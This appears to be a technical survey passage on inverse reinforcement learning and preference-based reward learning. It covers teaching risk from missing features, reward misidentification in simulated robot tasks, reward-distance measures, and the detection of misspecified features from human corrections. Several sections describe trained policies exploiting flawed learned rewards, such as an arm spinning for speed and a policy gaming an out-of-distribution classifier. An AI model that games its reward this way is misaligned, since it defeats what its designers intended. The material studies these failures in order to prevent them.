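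*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) bounds how much return a learner can lose because of missing features. The teacher knows the true reward w·φ(s), scaled so that w has length 1. The learner sees Lφ(s) instead of φ(s), where L is a matrix called the learner's worldview. L may drop some features or mix them, for example by reporting only the sum of two. The learner then uses any suitable algorithm, such as Abbeel and Ng's, to match the teacher's feature expectations as seen through L.

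The kernel of L is the set of vectors v for which Lv = 0, which are the changes in the features that the learner cannot notice. We can split the true weights into two perpendicular parts,

w = w_seen + w_hidden,

where w_hidden is the projection of w onto the kernel. The teaching risk ρ is the length of w_hidden. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward, and 1 if they can express none of it. For instance, take w = (0.8, 0.6). A learner that sees only the first feature has a teaching risk of 0.6. A learner that sees only the sum of the two features has a risk of 0.14, because the sum is nearly the same thing as the reward.

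Let d be the difference between the feature expectations of the teacher's policy and the learner's. If the learner matches perfectly in its own view, then Ld = 0, so d lies in the kernel. Since w_seen is perpendicular to everything in the kernel, only the hidden part contributes to the difference in return:

|w·d| = |w_hidden·d| ≤ ρ‖d‖.

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A small teaching risk therefore limits the loss, whichever matching policy the learner finds.

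In practice matching is only approximate. Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if ‖Ld‖ < ε, then

|w·d| < ε/σ + ρD.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which L stretches a vector perpendicular to its kernel. The proof splits d into a visible part and a hidden part, as it does w. L stretches the visible part of d by a factor of at least σ, so this part has length less than ε/σ. Since w has length 1, the visible part changes the return by less than ε/σ. The hidden part has length at most D and changes the return by at most ρD.

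The factor σ matters when L shrinks a feature without removing it. If it shrinks the feature a hundredfold, a mismatch that looks like 0.01 to the learner can be a true mismatch of 1. Closer imitation reduces ε/σ but does not affect ρD. If L removes nothing and preserves lengths, the bound is ε, which is Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

### Why the best demonstration can be a poor lesson

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. The agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at every step, but can only move inwards from either end. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The weight vector w is (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) divided by √2.5 (about 1.58), which gives it a length of 1.

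If the learner sees only the middle cell, whose weight is zero, L hides all of w and ρ = 1. If it also sees the last cell, the hidden weights are −1, −0.5 and 0.5 before scaling, so ρ = √(1.5/2.5) ≈ 0.77.

The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. The worst policy goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both pass through the middle cell equally often, so a learner that sees only that cell cannot distinguish them.

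The teacher could instead demonstrate a policy that goes to the middle and alternates between cells 3 and 4. Its mirror image alternates between cells 3 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows:

| Demonstrated policy | Return | Return of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between cells 4 and 5 (optimal) | 3.92 | −3.92 |
| Alternate between cells 3 and 4 | 1.32 | −1.32 |

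In each case the mirror image is the only other deterministic policy that the learner could confuse with the demonstration. The suboptimal lesson therefore raises the worst outcome from −3.92 to −1.32. It also lowers the best outcome, and if the learner were equally likely to pick either policy, both lessons would average zero. The suboptimal lesson is better only for a teacher who wants to guard against the worst case. The bound is close to exact for the optimal demonstration, where the two returns differ by 7.85 and ρ‖d‖ is 8.30.

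A related problem arises when the learner sees all the relevant features but cannot or will not copy the teacher. In *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), an agent collects stars worth 1.0 and pluses worth 0.9, but some learners avoid certain cells near the stars. A teacher who ignores this will demonstrate how to collect stars. The learner then copies the teacher as closely as it can while avoiding those cells, and may collect almost nothing, even though it could have collected pluses.

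In random 10-by-10 grids, a learner that avoided cells close to the stars earned 0.01 on average after learning from the optimal demonstrations, and 7.20 after learning from demonstrations that took its constraints into account. For a learner without constraints, the two kinds of demonstration worked equally well. Tschiatschek and colleagues also considered a teacher who does not know the constraints, but watches what the learner does after each lesson and adjusts the next one. This teacher did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

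### Optimal behaviour that looks like a mistake

Missing features can also make a perfect expert look careless. Haug and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if ρ is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward that the learner can express. (A reward of zero everywhere is a trivial exception.)

To see why, suppose the feature expectations of all possible policies fill a disc of radius 1, and let w = (0.8, 0.6) as before. The optimal policy is on the edge of the disc at (0.8, 0.6), where the return is 1. A learner that sees only the first feature can infer a reward that either increases or decreases with it. The best policies under these rewards have a first-feature value of 1 or −1, so the expert's 0.8 is optimal under neither. If the learner matches 0.8 exactly, it may still end up at (0.8, −0.6), where the return is only 0.28. The loss of 0.72 equals the bound, ρ‖d‖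 = 0.6 × 1.2.

The proof assumes that the set of feature expectations has a smooth boundary, as a disc does. Each point on a smooth boundary is the farthest point in only one direction, so each optimal policy is optimal for only one reward, up to scale. If a learner cannot express that reward, it cannot express any reward for which the policy is optimal.

A finite MDP does not meet this assumption. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the discounted visit frequencies of its policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. Feature expectations are a linear function of those frequencies, so they form a polytope too. At a corner, the same policy can be optimal for a range of rewards.

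The five cells provide a counterexample. When the learner sees the middle and last cells, ρ is 0.77, yet the optimal policy is also optimal for a reward of 1 in the last cell and 0 elsewhere. No other policy visits the last cell as much, so a learner that exactly matches the optimal policy's visits to it must behave optimally and have zero loss. But when the learner sees only the middle cell, the proposition's conclusion holds. The optimal policy passes through that cell, whereas a positive reward there would keep the agent near the middle and a negative one would keep it out.

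Haug and colleagues also limit how bad the expert can look. Their Theorem 2 shows that for some reward of unit length in the learner's features, the optimal policy falls short of the best by at most

D‖L‖ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖L‖ is the greatest factor by which L stretches any vector. This theorem does not need the smooth boundary. For the disc, the limit is 1.5 and the actual shortfall is 0.2. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model would put such a shortfall down to noise, just as it would with the doctors who seemed to make mistakes.

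### Teaching features as well as behaviour

Since no choice of demonstrations can remove the hidden part of w, Haug and colleagues let the teacher add features to the learner's view. This could mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. Each new feature adds a row to L.

The algorithm, TRGREEDY, limits the teacher to a fixed list of features, because a teacher who could add any feature could add the true reward itself and reduce ρ to zero at once. In each round, the teacher adds the feature that reduces ρ the most, and the learner trains a new policy to match the demonstrations on the features it now has.

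With the five cells, a learner that sees only the middle one would start by learning about the first or the last cell, which reduces ρ from 1 to 0.77. Learning about the other then reduces it to 0.45. If the list included a feature that counts visits to the last cell minus visits to the first, adding that feature alone would reduce ρ to 0.45.

The experiments used grid worlds divided into square blocks, with one feature per block. The first tested whether teaching risk predicts performance. On a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random views of 1 to 100 dimensions and had them imitate an optimal policy. Performance varied less as the risk fell, as a worst-case bound would suggest. But many learners did well despite a fairly high risk, so the bound was usually far too pessimistic.

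Part of the reason is that ρ falls slowly when features are random. A random view with 75 of the 100 dimensions hides a quarter of the squared length of w on average, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.5. Learners also did better when the discount factor was higher. A learner with little discounting only needs to know about one good place, even a distant one, but heavy discounting means it has to find a good place quickly, so it needs to know about most of them.

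A second experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with a few very good blocks and a few very bad ones. In most of 100 trials, TRGREEDY first taught a feature for one of these blocks.

The third experiment compared three ways of choosing from 70 random candidate features, in 100 random grids. TRGREEDY did much better than choosing at random, and slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's training with every remaining feature and picked the best. That method took far longer and requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm, whereas with TRGREEDY the teacher only needs to know w and what L hides.

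### What the bound requires

Haug and colleagues assume a finite number of states, but their proof of Theorem 1 also works for continuous states with bounded features. The proof uses only the feature expectations and the fact that they are bounded, so it does not depend on the form of the dynamics.

The size of D is a bigger problem. If feature vectors have length at most 1, D can be as large as 2/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99, while the largest possible return is 100. With D at 200, ρ would have to be 0.005 or less to guarantee a loss of no more than 1 per cent of that return. A tighter bound would need a better estimate of D, which means finding the policies that are farthest apart, and that requires a model or a simulator.

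The value of ρ also depends on units. Suppose that two features have equal weights and the learner sees only the first, so that ρ = 0.71. If we measure the hidden feature in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller. This reduces ρ to 0.10, although the learner is missing as much as before. The hidden feature's expectations now spread over a range ten times as wide, which raises D, so a teaching risk means little without the matching value of D.

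The most serious limit is that computing ρ requires the true weights. In NeurIPS's reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer asked how anyone could compute the risk in practice, since people usually turn to IRL because they don't know the weights. The learner can't compute it. Whenever L hides anything, some possible w lies in the kernel, so a learner that knows nothing about w cannot rule out a risk of 1. The teacher can compute it only if they can write down their own reward and know what the learner observes. Someone teaching a robot by demonstration often can't write down their reward, and if the learner is a neural network, they can't easily tell what it observes.

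*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the learner's problem as starting with an incomplete set of features and finding both the features and the reward that best explain the demonstrations. Benac and colleagues have a more modest goal, to estimate how much information the learner is missing. Their method first fits one reward to all the recorded data and freezes it. For each episode, it then finds the smallest change to that reward that would make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. In their tests, these changes grew with the amount of relevant information withheld, and withholding unimportant features had little effect.

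The method attributes all unexplained behaviour to missing information, but does not recover that information. If the doctors were making mistakes, the estimate would be too high. A hidden feature that varies with a visible one makes the estimate too low. In the choice between A and B, a weight of 2 on x predicts the person's behaviour exactly as well as the true reward does, so those choices give no evidence that u is missing.

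### Learned and nonlinear features

A neural network's features are not usually a linear function of the person's, so no matrix L connects them and ρ is undefined. We can still measure how closely a weighted sum of the learned features approximates the true reward. The largest error at any state then limits the loss under perfect matching, as it does for Abbeel and Ng's features.

*Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) proposes a similar measure that does not require the reward. It is how accurately a linear map can recover the person's features from the robot's, minus a penalty for each extra feature the robot uses. Requiring the map to be linear keeps the comparison strict, since a complex enough function might recover almost anything from raw camera images, but only with many labelled examples. The paper warns that features learned without human input, as in Deep RLSP and successor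 feature matching, may not correspond to what people care about.

Both measures depend heavily on which states we test. A weight of 2 on x reproduces the true reward exactly on options A and B but gives an error of −6 on option C. A network trained to predict choices between A and B can discard u without losing accuracy, and a test on held-out choices of the same kind would not detect this. We would have to test the features on states where the relationship between x and u differs from that in A and B, which are also the states that a policy trained on the wrong reward may steer towards.

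One response is to learn a larger set of features, in the hope that it includes everything that matters. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies when this works for a person who gives feedback on what they believe an AI system has done. The learned features may be any function of a trajectory. The model can express the true return if some linear map translates these features into the person's features, both for what actually happened and for what the person believes happened. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity among the returns that the model can express, it identifies the true one.

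The second condition becomes harder to meet as the set of features grows. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four pieces of code and does not notice that one contains a security vulnerability. Vulnerability is among the model's features, so no feature is missing. But as far as the person knows, none of the four pieces has a vulnerability, so their ratings are compatible with any weight on that feature, including a positive weight that rewards insecure code. A fifth piece with a vulnerability that the person notices is enough to determine the weight, provided the learner knows which vulnerabilities the person noticed.

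## Three robot tasks where accurate reward models failed

A reward with a weight of 2 on x predicted every choice between options A and B, but failed on option C. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports similar failures in simulated robots, even when the reward was learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The paper calls this problem reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts held-out data well but a policy that maximises it behaves badly.

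### Accurate predictions and failed policies

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on the patient's arm. Tien and colleagues used each task's true reward to train an expert and to label comparisons between trajectories, but did not give it to the learner. To get trajectories of varying quality, they replaced a share of the expert's actions, from none to all, with random ones. Their largest dataset contained all 52,326 pairwise comparisons of 324 trajectories.

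A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The results are averages over three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
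| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's total for its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's total for the true-reward policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The bad policies resulted from the learned reward, not from a failure of reinforcement learning to find good ones. The last two rows show that in all three tasks, the bad policy earned more of the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. If reinforcement learning had been the problem, the bad policy would have earned less.

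The same check gave the opposite result for the two-legged runner. The policy trained on the learned reward reached only about a third of the true return, but the learned reward scored that policy at 191 and the policy trained on the true reward at 816, so the optimiser had failed to maximise the learned reward. Tien and colleagues think the runner's reward was easier to learn because it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs.

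Increasing the data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the reward models' accuracy on all three tasks and raised success in Feeding from 6 to 60 per cent, but the average true return in Reacher fell from −13 to −43. When a simulated person chose by the Boltzmann model, mislabelling fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs, the policies were far worse than with perfect labels, even though test accuracy was at least as high. One reward model with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent.

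However, more accurate reward models generally led to better policies in *ResponseRank* (2025), which tested a new way of learning from preferences on the runner and three other control tasks.

### A small weight on speed

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance from the tip to the target and on the torques. The network also received the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates. These are distractor features, which do not affect the true reward but may be correlated with it in the data. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training trajectories, and the network learned to reward it slightly. The resulting policy folds the arm and spins it as fast as it can.

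A small weight can have this effect because a policy can push a feature far beyond its range in the data. As an invented example, suppose the learned reward is

−distance + 0.02 × speed,

and that distances in the data go up to 0.4 and speeds up to 5. Speed then contributes at most 0.1 per step, so it seldom changes which of two trajectories has the higher total. But an arm that spins at a speed of 50 gains 1 per step, more than it could ever gain by reaching the target.

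Tien and colleagues computed the gradient of the reward with respect to each input and found that the network had made mistakes besides the one involving speed. The reward also increased with one component of the distance to the target and with one of the two torques. Removing distractor features from the input improved the policy almost in proportion to the number removed, but it did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a feature relevant to the task.

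### Distance with the wrong sign

In the Feeding task, the network receives the spoon's position relative to the mouth, and most training trajectories approach from the front. Let x be the signed distance along the line of approach, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. Closeness to the mouth is −|x|, which equals x when x is negative, so a reward of x fits the data from the front perfectly. But at x = 0.3, behind the patient's head, closeness is −0.3 while this reward is +0.3, higher than its value of 0 at the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

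A linear reward with x as its only feature cannot express closeness, because w·x either rises or falls along the whole line. With equal amounts of data from both sides, the best weight would be about zero. Adding |x| as a feature lets the model express the correct reward, but data from the front still isn't enough to identify it, since any division of the weight between x and −|x| fits equally well there. A neural network can compute |x| itself, but it still needs data from behind the head.

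### Missing information about food and scratching

Tien and colleagues also trained a Feeding reward without the inputs that describe the food. The policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in 4.0 per cent of trials. When the reward network received the food inputs, the policy succeeded in 97.3 per cent. This is well above the 60.3 per cent in the main results, so the set-ups evidently differed. Larger reward networks did help on this task. The network without food inputs put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and on some irrelevant joint movements, much as the learner in the previous section attributed the effect of a hidden feature to a visible one.

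A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0 per cent of trials, even though its inputs did not include the food. The simulator still counted spilled food during training, so the policy could learn which movements keep food on the spoon and then repeat them. A reward network whose inputs also omit the food has no direct way to tell a full spoon from an empty one, so a robot's sensors can be good enough for performing a task but not for learning its reward.

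The reward model for Itch Scratching failed for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since its last contact, and does not press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to check these conditions, but it never learned to combine them, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added a single input, "scratched", indicating whether the robot had just made a valid scratch. They suspect that the network instead learns simpler correlations that hold throughout a trajectory and involve only a few variables.

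### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To compare the learned and true rewards directly, Tien and colleagues used a measure called EPIC, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to ignore differences that never affect the best policy. It first removes shaping by replacing R(s,a,s′) with

R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ],

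where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If someone has added a shaping term γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward, the averages in the brackets cancel it. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

√( (1 − ρ)/2 ).

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree up to shaping and scale, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites.

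The answer depends on the chosen transitions. For rewards that depend only on the state reached, the first step only subtracts an average, so we can work out the distance between x and −|x| by hand. We assume the spoon's positions are spread evenly over each range.

| Positions compared | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the mouth (x from −1 to 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Both sides (−1 to 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
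| Behind the mouth (0 to 1) | −1 | 1 |

Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in their learned rewards. In one comparison, a large network's reward was closer to the true reward than a small network's on the training data (distances of 0.210 and 0.233). On the states that the trained policies visited, the large network's reward was farther from the true reward than the small network's (0.707 and 0.598) and was uncorrelated with it. The reward without food data was already 0.684 from the true reward on the training data. Missing information can therefore show up before any policy is trained, provided one knows the true reward.

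Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss in return. For finite states and actions, the loss is at most

16K ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × distance,

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that every transition made by either reward's optimal policy is at least 1/K times as common in the comparison data. If the data contain no fast spinning, no finite K will do for a policy that spins, and the bound guarantees nothing.

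EPIC also has a problem with learned rewards because it averages over randomly combined states, including pairs that no robot could move between in one step, where a network's output is close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the next states from a transition model. In two simulated environments, its distance predicted policy performance much better than EPIC did. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that bound the worst-case loss from below as well as from above, so a large distance is also informative.

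### What carries over to linear rewards

Tien and colleagues' rewards were neural networks trained on comparisons of fixed trajectories. Maximum-entropy IRL, which learns from demonstrations, is partly protected against the spinning arm because it subtracts the feature counts of the learner's own policy at every update. If the policy began to spin, the weight on speed would fall. Bayesian REX learns from fixed rankings without this subtraction, and the idle policies in its Atari tests exploited the learned reward in much the same way.

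A linear learner without information about the food can match the expert's spoon movements on average and still spill. "Scratched" is also a missing feature for a linear reward, even if all the measurements needed to compute it are available, because no weighted sum of positions and forces can express "touching, and moved far enough, and not pressing too hard".

For linear rewards, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives how many comparisons are enough to guarantee that choosing among a robot's plans by the learned reward will improve the true return. The number grows in proportion to how much more the plans vary in their features than the compared trajectories did. The result assumes that the features can express the true reward.

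### Data and reasons that separate correlated features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study reward confusion. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. Successful trajectories end with still water, so a learner may reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. Their method repeatedly picks the trajectory whose rank would be most informative, uses a few queries to place it in a complete ranking, and derives all the comparisons the ranking implies.

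With 300 questions, the method's average return in a world with lava was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. In a larger test, the method failed in 2 of 25 runs and ordinary preference learning failed in 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times their method's data, but it is five times as many questions. The choice of trajectories matters at least as much as having a complete ranking of them. A complete ranking is not enough by itself, since Tien and colleagues' comparisons already amounted to a complete ranking of 324 trajectories.

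Changing the scene can also break a correlation. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) assumes a linear reward and samples several weight vectors that fit the answers so far. It plans the best trajectory for each and searches for an environment, for example one with gravel in place of grass, where comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative. The paper reports more accurate rewards than earlier methods, with fewer questions.

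In Ngui, McBeth and Amato's *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a person corrects the robot by moving objects while it repeats the same motion. If someone instead pulls a robot arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, the arm also moves away from the cup. None of the models tested could learn from such pulls that only the laptop mattered. When the person moved the laptop, one of the models learned approximately the right feature. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves, so the paper doesn't show how other people would use the method.

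People can also say why they prefer one trajectory to another. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward θ·φ(τ), where φ(τ) are learned features of a trajectory τ and a language model computes θ from a description of the task. The language model also turns the stated reason into a vector ψ. The method splits φ(τ) into a part along ψ and a part perpendicular to it. It trains the first part to predict the preference by itself and the perpendicular part to contribute the same reward to both trajectories.

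In one test, a robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. When the colours were swapped, accuracy was 54.0 per cent for ordinary learning, 82.0 per cent for learning with reasons, and 78.3 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. In a pushing task with camera images, the background colour was the distractor. After a swap, ordinary learning was right only 23.3 per cent of the time, much worse than guessing, while a less strict version of the method reached 79.3 per cent. A program generated all the reasons, and real people's reasons may be less reliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has the robot ask about specific features instead.

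Language models have similar problems with distractors such as the length or formatting of an answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers labelled as ties, which teach the reward model to ignore whatever differs between them. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that most reduce reliance on such distractors.

### Testing a reward where the policy will go

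Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. They penalised the policy for visiting states that a classifier flagged as unlike the training data, but the policy exploited the classifier as well. They also ran 50 rounds of collecting new trajectories from the latest policy, labelling comparisons that included them, and updating the reward and the policy. The reward model's test error remained very low, but the policy still performed poorly, although they describe this experiment as preliminary.

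Bakshi and Bose learned a reward from 300 human comparisons, and it predicted held-out comparisons with 97 per cent accuracy. They used it to control a simulated robot that starts from a policy cloned from demonstrations. At each step, the robot generates 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them with the learned reward and executes an average weighted towards the high-scoring ones. The cloned policy alone opened a drawer in all 10 trials. When the planner strongly favoured high scores, the robot opened the drawer in none of 20 trials.

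The person could not decide between the two trajectories in 55 of the 300 pairs. With only the decided pairs, the planner never opened the drawer. When Bakshi and Bose ranked the two trajectories in every pair by true return, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 trials. The planner has to choose among similar plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that people find hardest.

Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor measure of this ability. Another reward, learned from 500 simulated comparisons, was 88 per cent accurate on held-out pairs but had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return of the planner's options. Using half of the 500 comparisons on the planner's trajectories raised the true return from 504 to 834, still slightly below the 898 that the cloned policy scored without search. The planner reached 975 when the researchers also lowered the scores of plans on which five reward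 networks disagreed.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that can go unnoticed even after training. They trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet using rewards from Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 11 points more often. On a physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, up from 8.3 per cent, while success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent.

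The Boltzmann formula explains why both outcomes became more common. If training multiplies each trajectory's probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales, a small amount of training makes an outcome more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all trajectories. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but the average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most failures achieved very little. Training therefore replaced these low-reward failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

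This gives a test that needs only trajectories from the untrained policy and someone to label the outcomes. Its predictions were right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. They also found a way to repair the reward for robots trained in simulation. After each attempt, they return every object that the instruction does not mention to its original place, render the images again and score the new images. On the physical robot, policies trained with this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials and the right one in 18.3 per cent.

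## Robots that notice and learn a missing feature

When a person working beside a robot physically corrects it, the correction can provide evidence that the robot's features are inadequate before anyone trains a policy. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a seven-joint robot arm that carries a cup to a table. In their opening example, a person wants the cup to stay near the table and pushes the arm down. The robot has no feature for height, so none of its possible rewards explains the push.

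### Why an ordinary posterior misreads the push

A posterior over reward weights only compares the rewards the learner can express. A push that is improbable under all of them still raises the probability of whichever reward makes it least improbable. A downward push that also moves the cup slightly away from a laptop therefore raises the weight on avoiding laptops, and more pushes of the same kind increase the robot's confidence in this mistake.

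Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to infer how well the robot's features explain the person at the same time as the weights. They use the Boltzmann model with a parameter β for the person's reliability:

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w·f(τ)) / Σ exp(β w·f(τ′)), summed over possible trajectories τ′.

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a high β they nearly always choose the best trajectory. Most methods fix β in advance. Here the robot keeps a joint posterior,

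P(w, β | τ) ∝ P(τ | w, β) P(w, β),

with the length of w fixed at 1 so that only β sets the scale of the reward. At β = 0 all weights predict the demonstration equally well, so it says nothing about which are right. The more of the posterior lies near β = 0, the less the robot learns about w.

As an invented example, suppose that three routes to the table are possible:

| Route | Effort | Closeness to laptop |
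|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 |
| Detour around the laptop | 1 | 0 |
| Low over the table | 1 | 0.5 |

The robot considers two rewards, one that penalises only effort and one that penalises only closeness to the laptop. It also considers two values of β, 0 and 3, and starts with all four combinations equally likely. The next table compares its conclusions with those of a robot that assumes β = 3.

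| Demonstrations | Belief in "avoid the laptop", β fixed at 3 | Same belief, β inferred | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detour | 95% | 75% | 45% |
| Three detours | over 99% | 93% | 13% |
| One low route | 79% | 57% | 75% |
| Three low routes | 98% | 53% | 93% |

After three low routes, the robot with a fixed β is almost certain that the person cares about the laptop. The other robot has learned almost nothing about the laptop but has good evidence that neither reward explains the person's behaviour. This caution also makes it learn more slowly from the detours, which its features do explain.

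The best response to a low β depends on the robot's job. Bobu and colleagues suggest the robot could stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input, or plan for the average reward under the joint posterior, which stays close to the prior when β is low.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

In a test of the method on demonstrations, 12 people guided a real robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's features were effort, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It compared 19 weight vectors at nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and approximated the sum over trajectories with 1,500 samples.

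| People's goal | Did the robot have the feature? | Inference from single demonstrations | Inference from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high β for 10 of 12 people | Correct weights, β about 1 |
| Keep away from their own body | No | Low β, no preferred weights | Still lower β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop in some cases, low β in others | Low β, with some preference for avoiding the laptop |
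| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | Several weight vectors plausible | Correct weights, fairly high β |

The method worked as intended in the first two rows and failed in the other two. From the second starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot attributed them to the wrong feature with high confidence. In the last row, the feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path lowers the cup to table height immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which made a single demonstration look like a poor attempt at something else.

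### Learning less from some pushes

Corrections have to be interpreted while the arm is moving, which leaves no time to compare many combinations of w and β. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that the person first decides what feature values the new trajectory should have and then pushes as economically as possible to get them. This gives the estimate

β̂ = k / [ 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) ],

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the cost of effort to the person.

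Suppose that the robot's only feature is sideways distance from the laptop, and let k = 2 and λ = 1. A push of 4 units sideways and 0.5 down has a squared length of 16.25. The sideways part alone has a squared length of 16 and would change the feature by the same amount, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 0.25) = 4. For a push of 1 unit sideways and 4 down, the squared lengths are 17 and 1, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 16) ≈ 0.06. The person who made the second push probably had a reason other than the laptop.

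The robot then turns β̂ into a probability p that its features explain the push, and updates its weights by

new w = w + αp [ f(pushed trajectory) − f(planned trajectory) ],

where α is a step size. Earlier methods in effect set p = 1 for every push. To find out how p should depend on β̂, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 more people, whom they had told which feature to correct. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). This calibration needs examples of pushes about features that the robot lacks, so someone has to think of some such features beforehand.

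Another 12 people took part in the main user study. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants saw the faulty motion and the desired one, then corrected the arm as it ran the new method and a method with a fixed β, without knowing how either worked.

When the robot lacked the feature, inferring β brought the final trajectory's feature values significantly closer to the desired ones (p = 0.001), and the weights fluctuated less during learning. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported fewer signs of unintended learning with the new method, such as having to undo their own corrections. But they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because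 a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can avoid learning something false about the table but still cannot learn to keep the cup upright.

### A missing feature or a noisy person

A low β shows that the person's behaviour is improbable under the robot's model, which can happen even when no feature is missing. The person may be clumsy or pursuing a known feature in an unexpected way, like the people who lowered the cup gradually. A missing feature can also look like noise. In Cramer's simulations, leaving out an unrelated variable made people seem less consistent.

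More demonstrations help if they are varied. Random errors point in different directions, so the robot can eventually identify the correct weights, as it did when given all 12 demonstrations of keeping the cup near the table. A missing feature causes consistent departures that no weights explain. However, β alone does not record the direction of a departure, so the robot has to examine the whole posterior across many situations.

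A high β does not prove that the learner has the right features either. In the earlier choice between options A and B, a learner without the feature u explained the person's behaviour exactly, so it would infer β = 2, the same as a learner with the correct feature. Bobu and colleagues concede that this problem gets worse as the set of features grows, because a large set can nearly always explain a single push. They expect that only many diverse inputs would then reveal the error. Their demonstration experiments used at most three features, and a network with thousands of parameters could fit far more pushes with an incorrect explanation.

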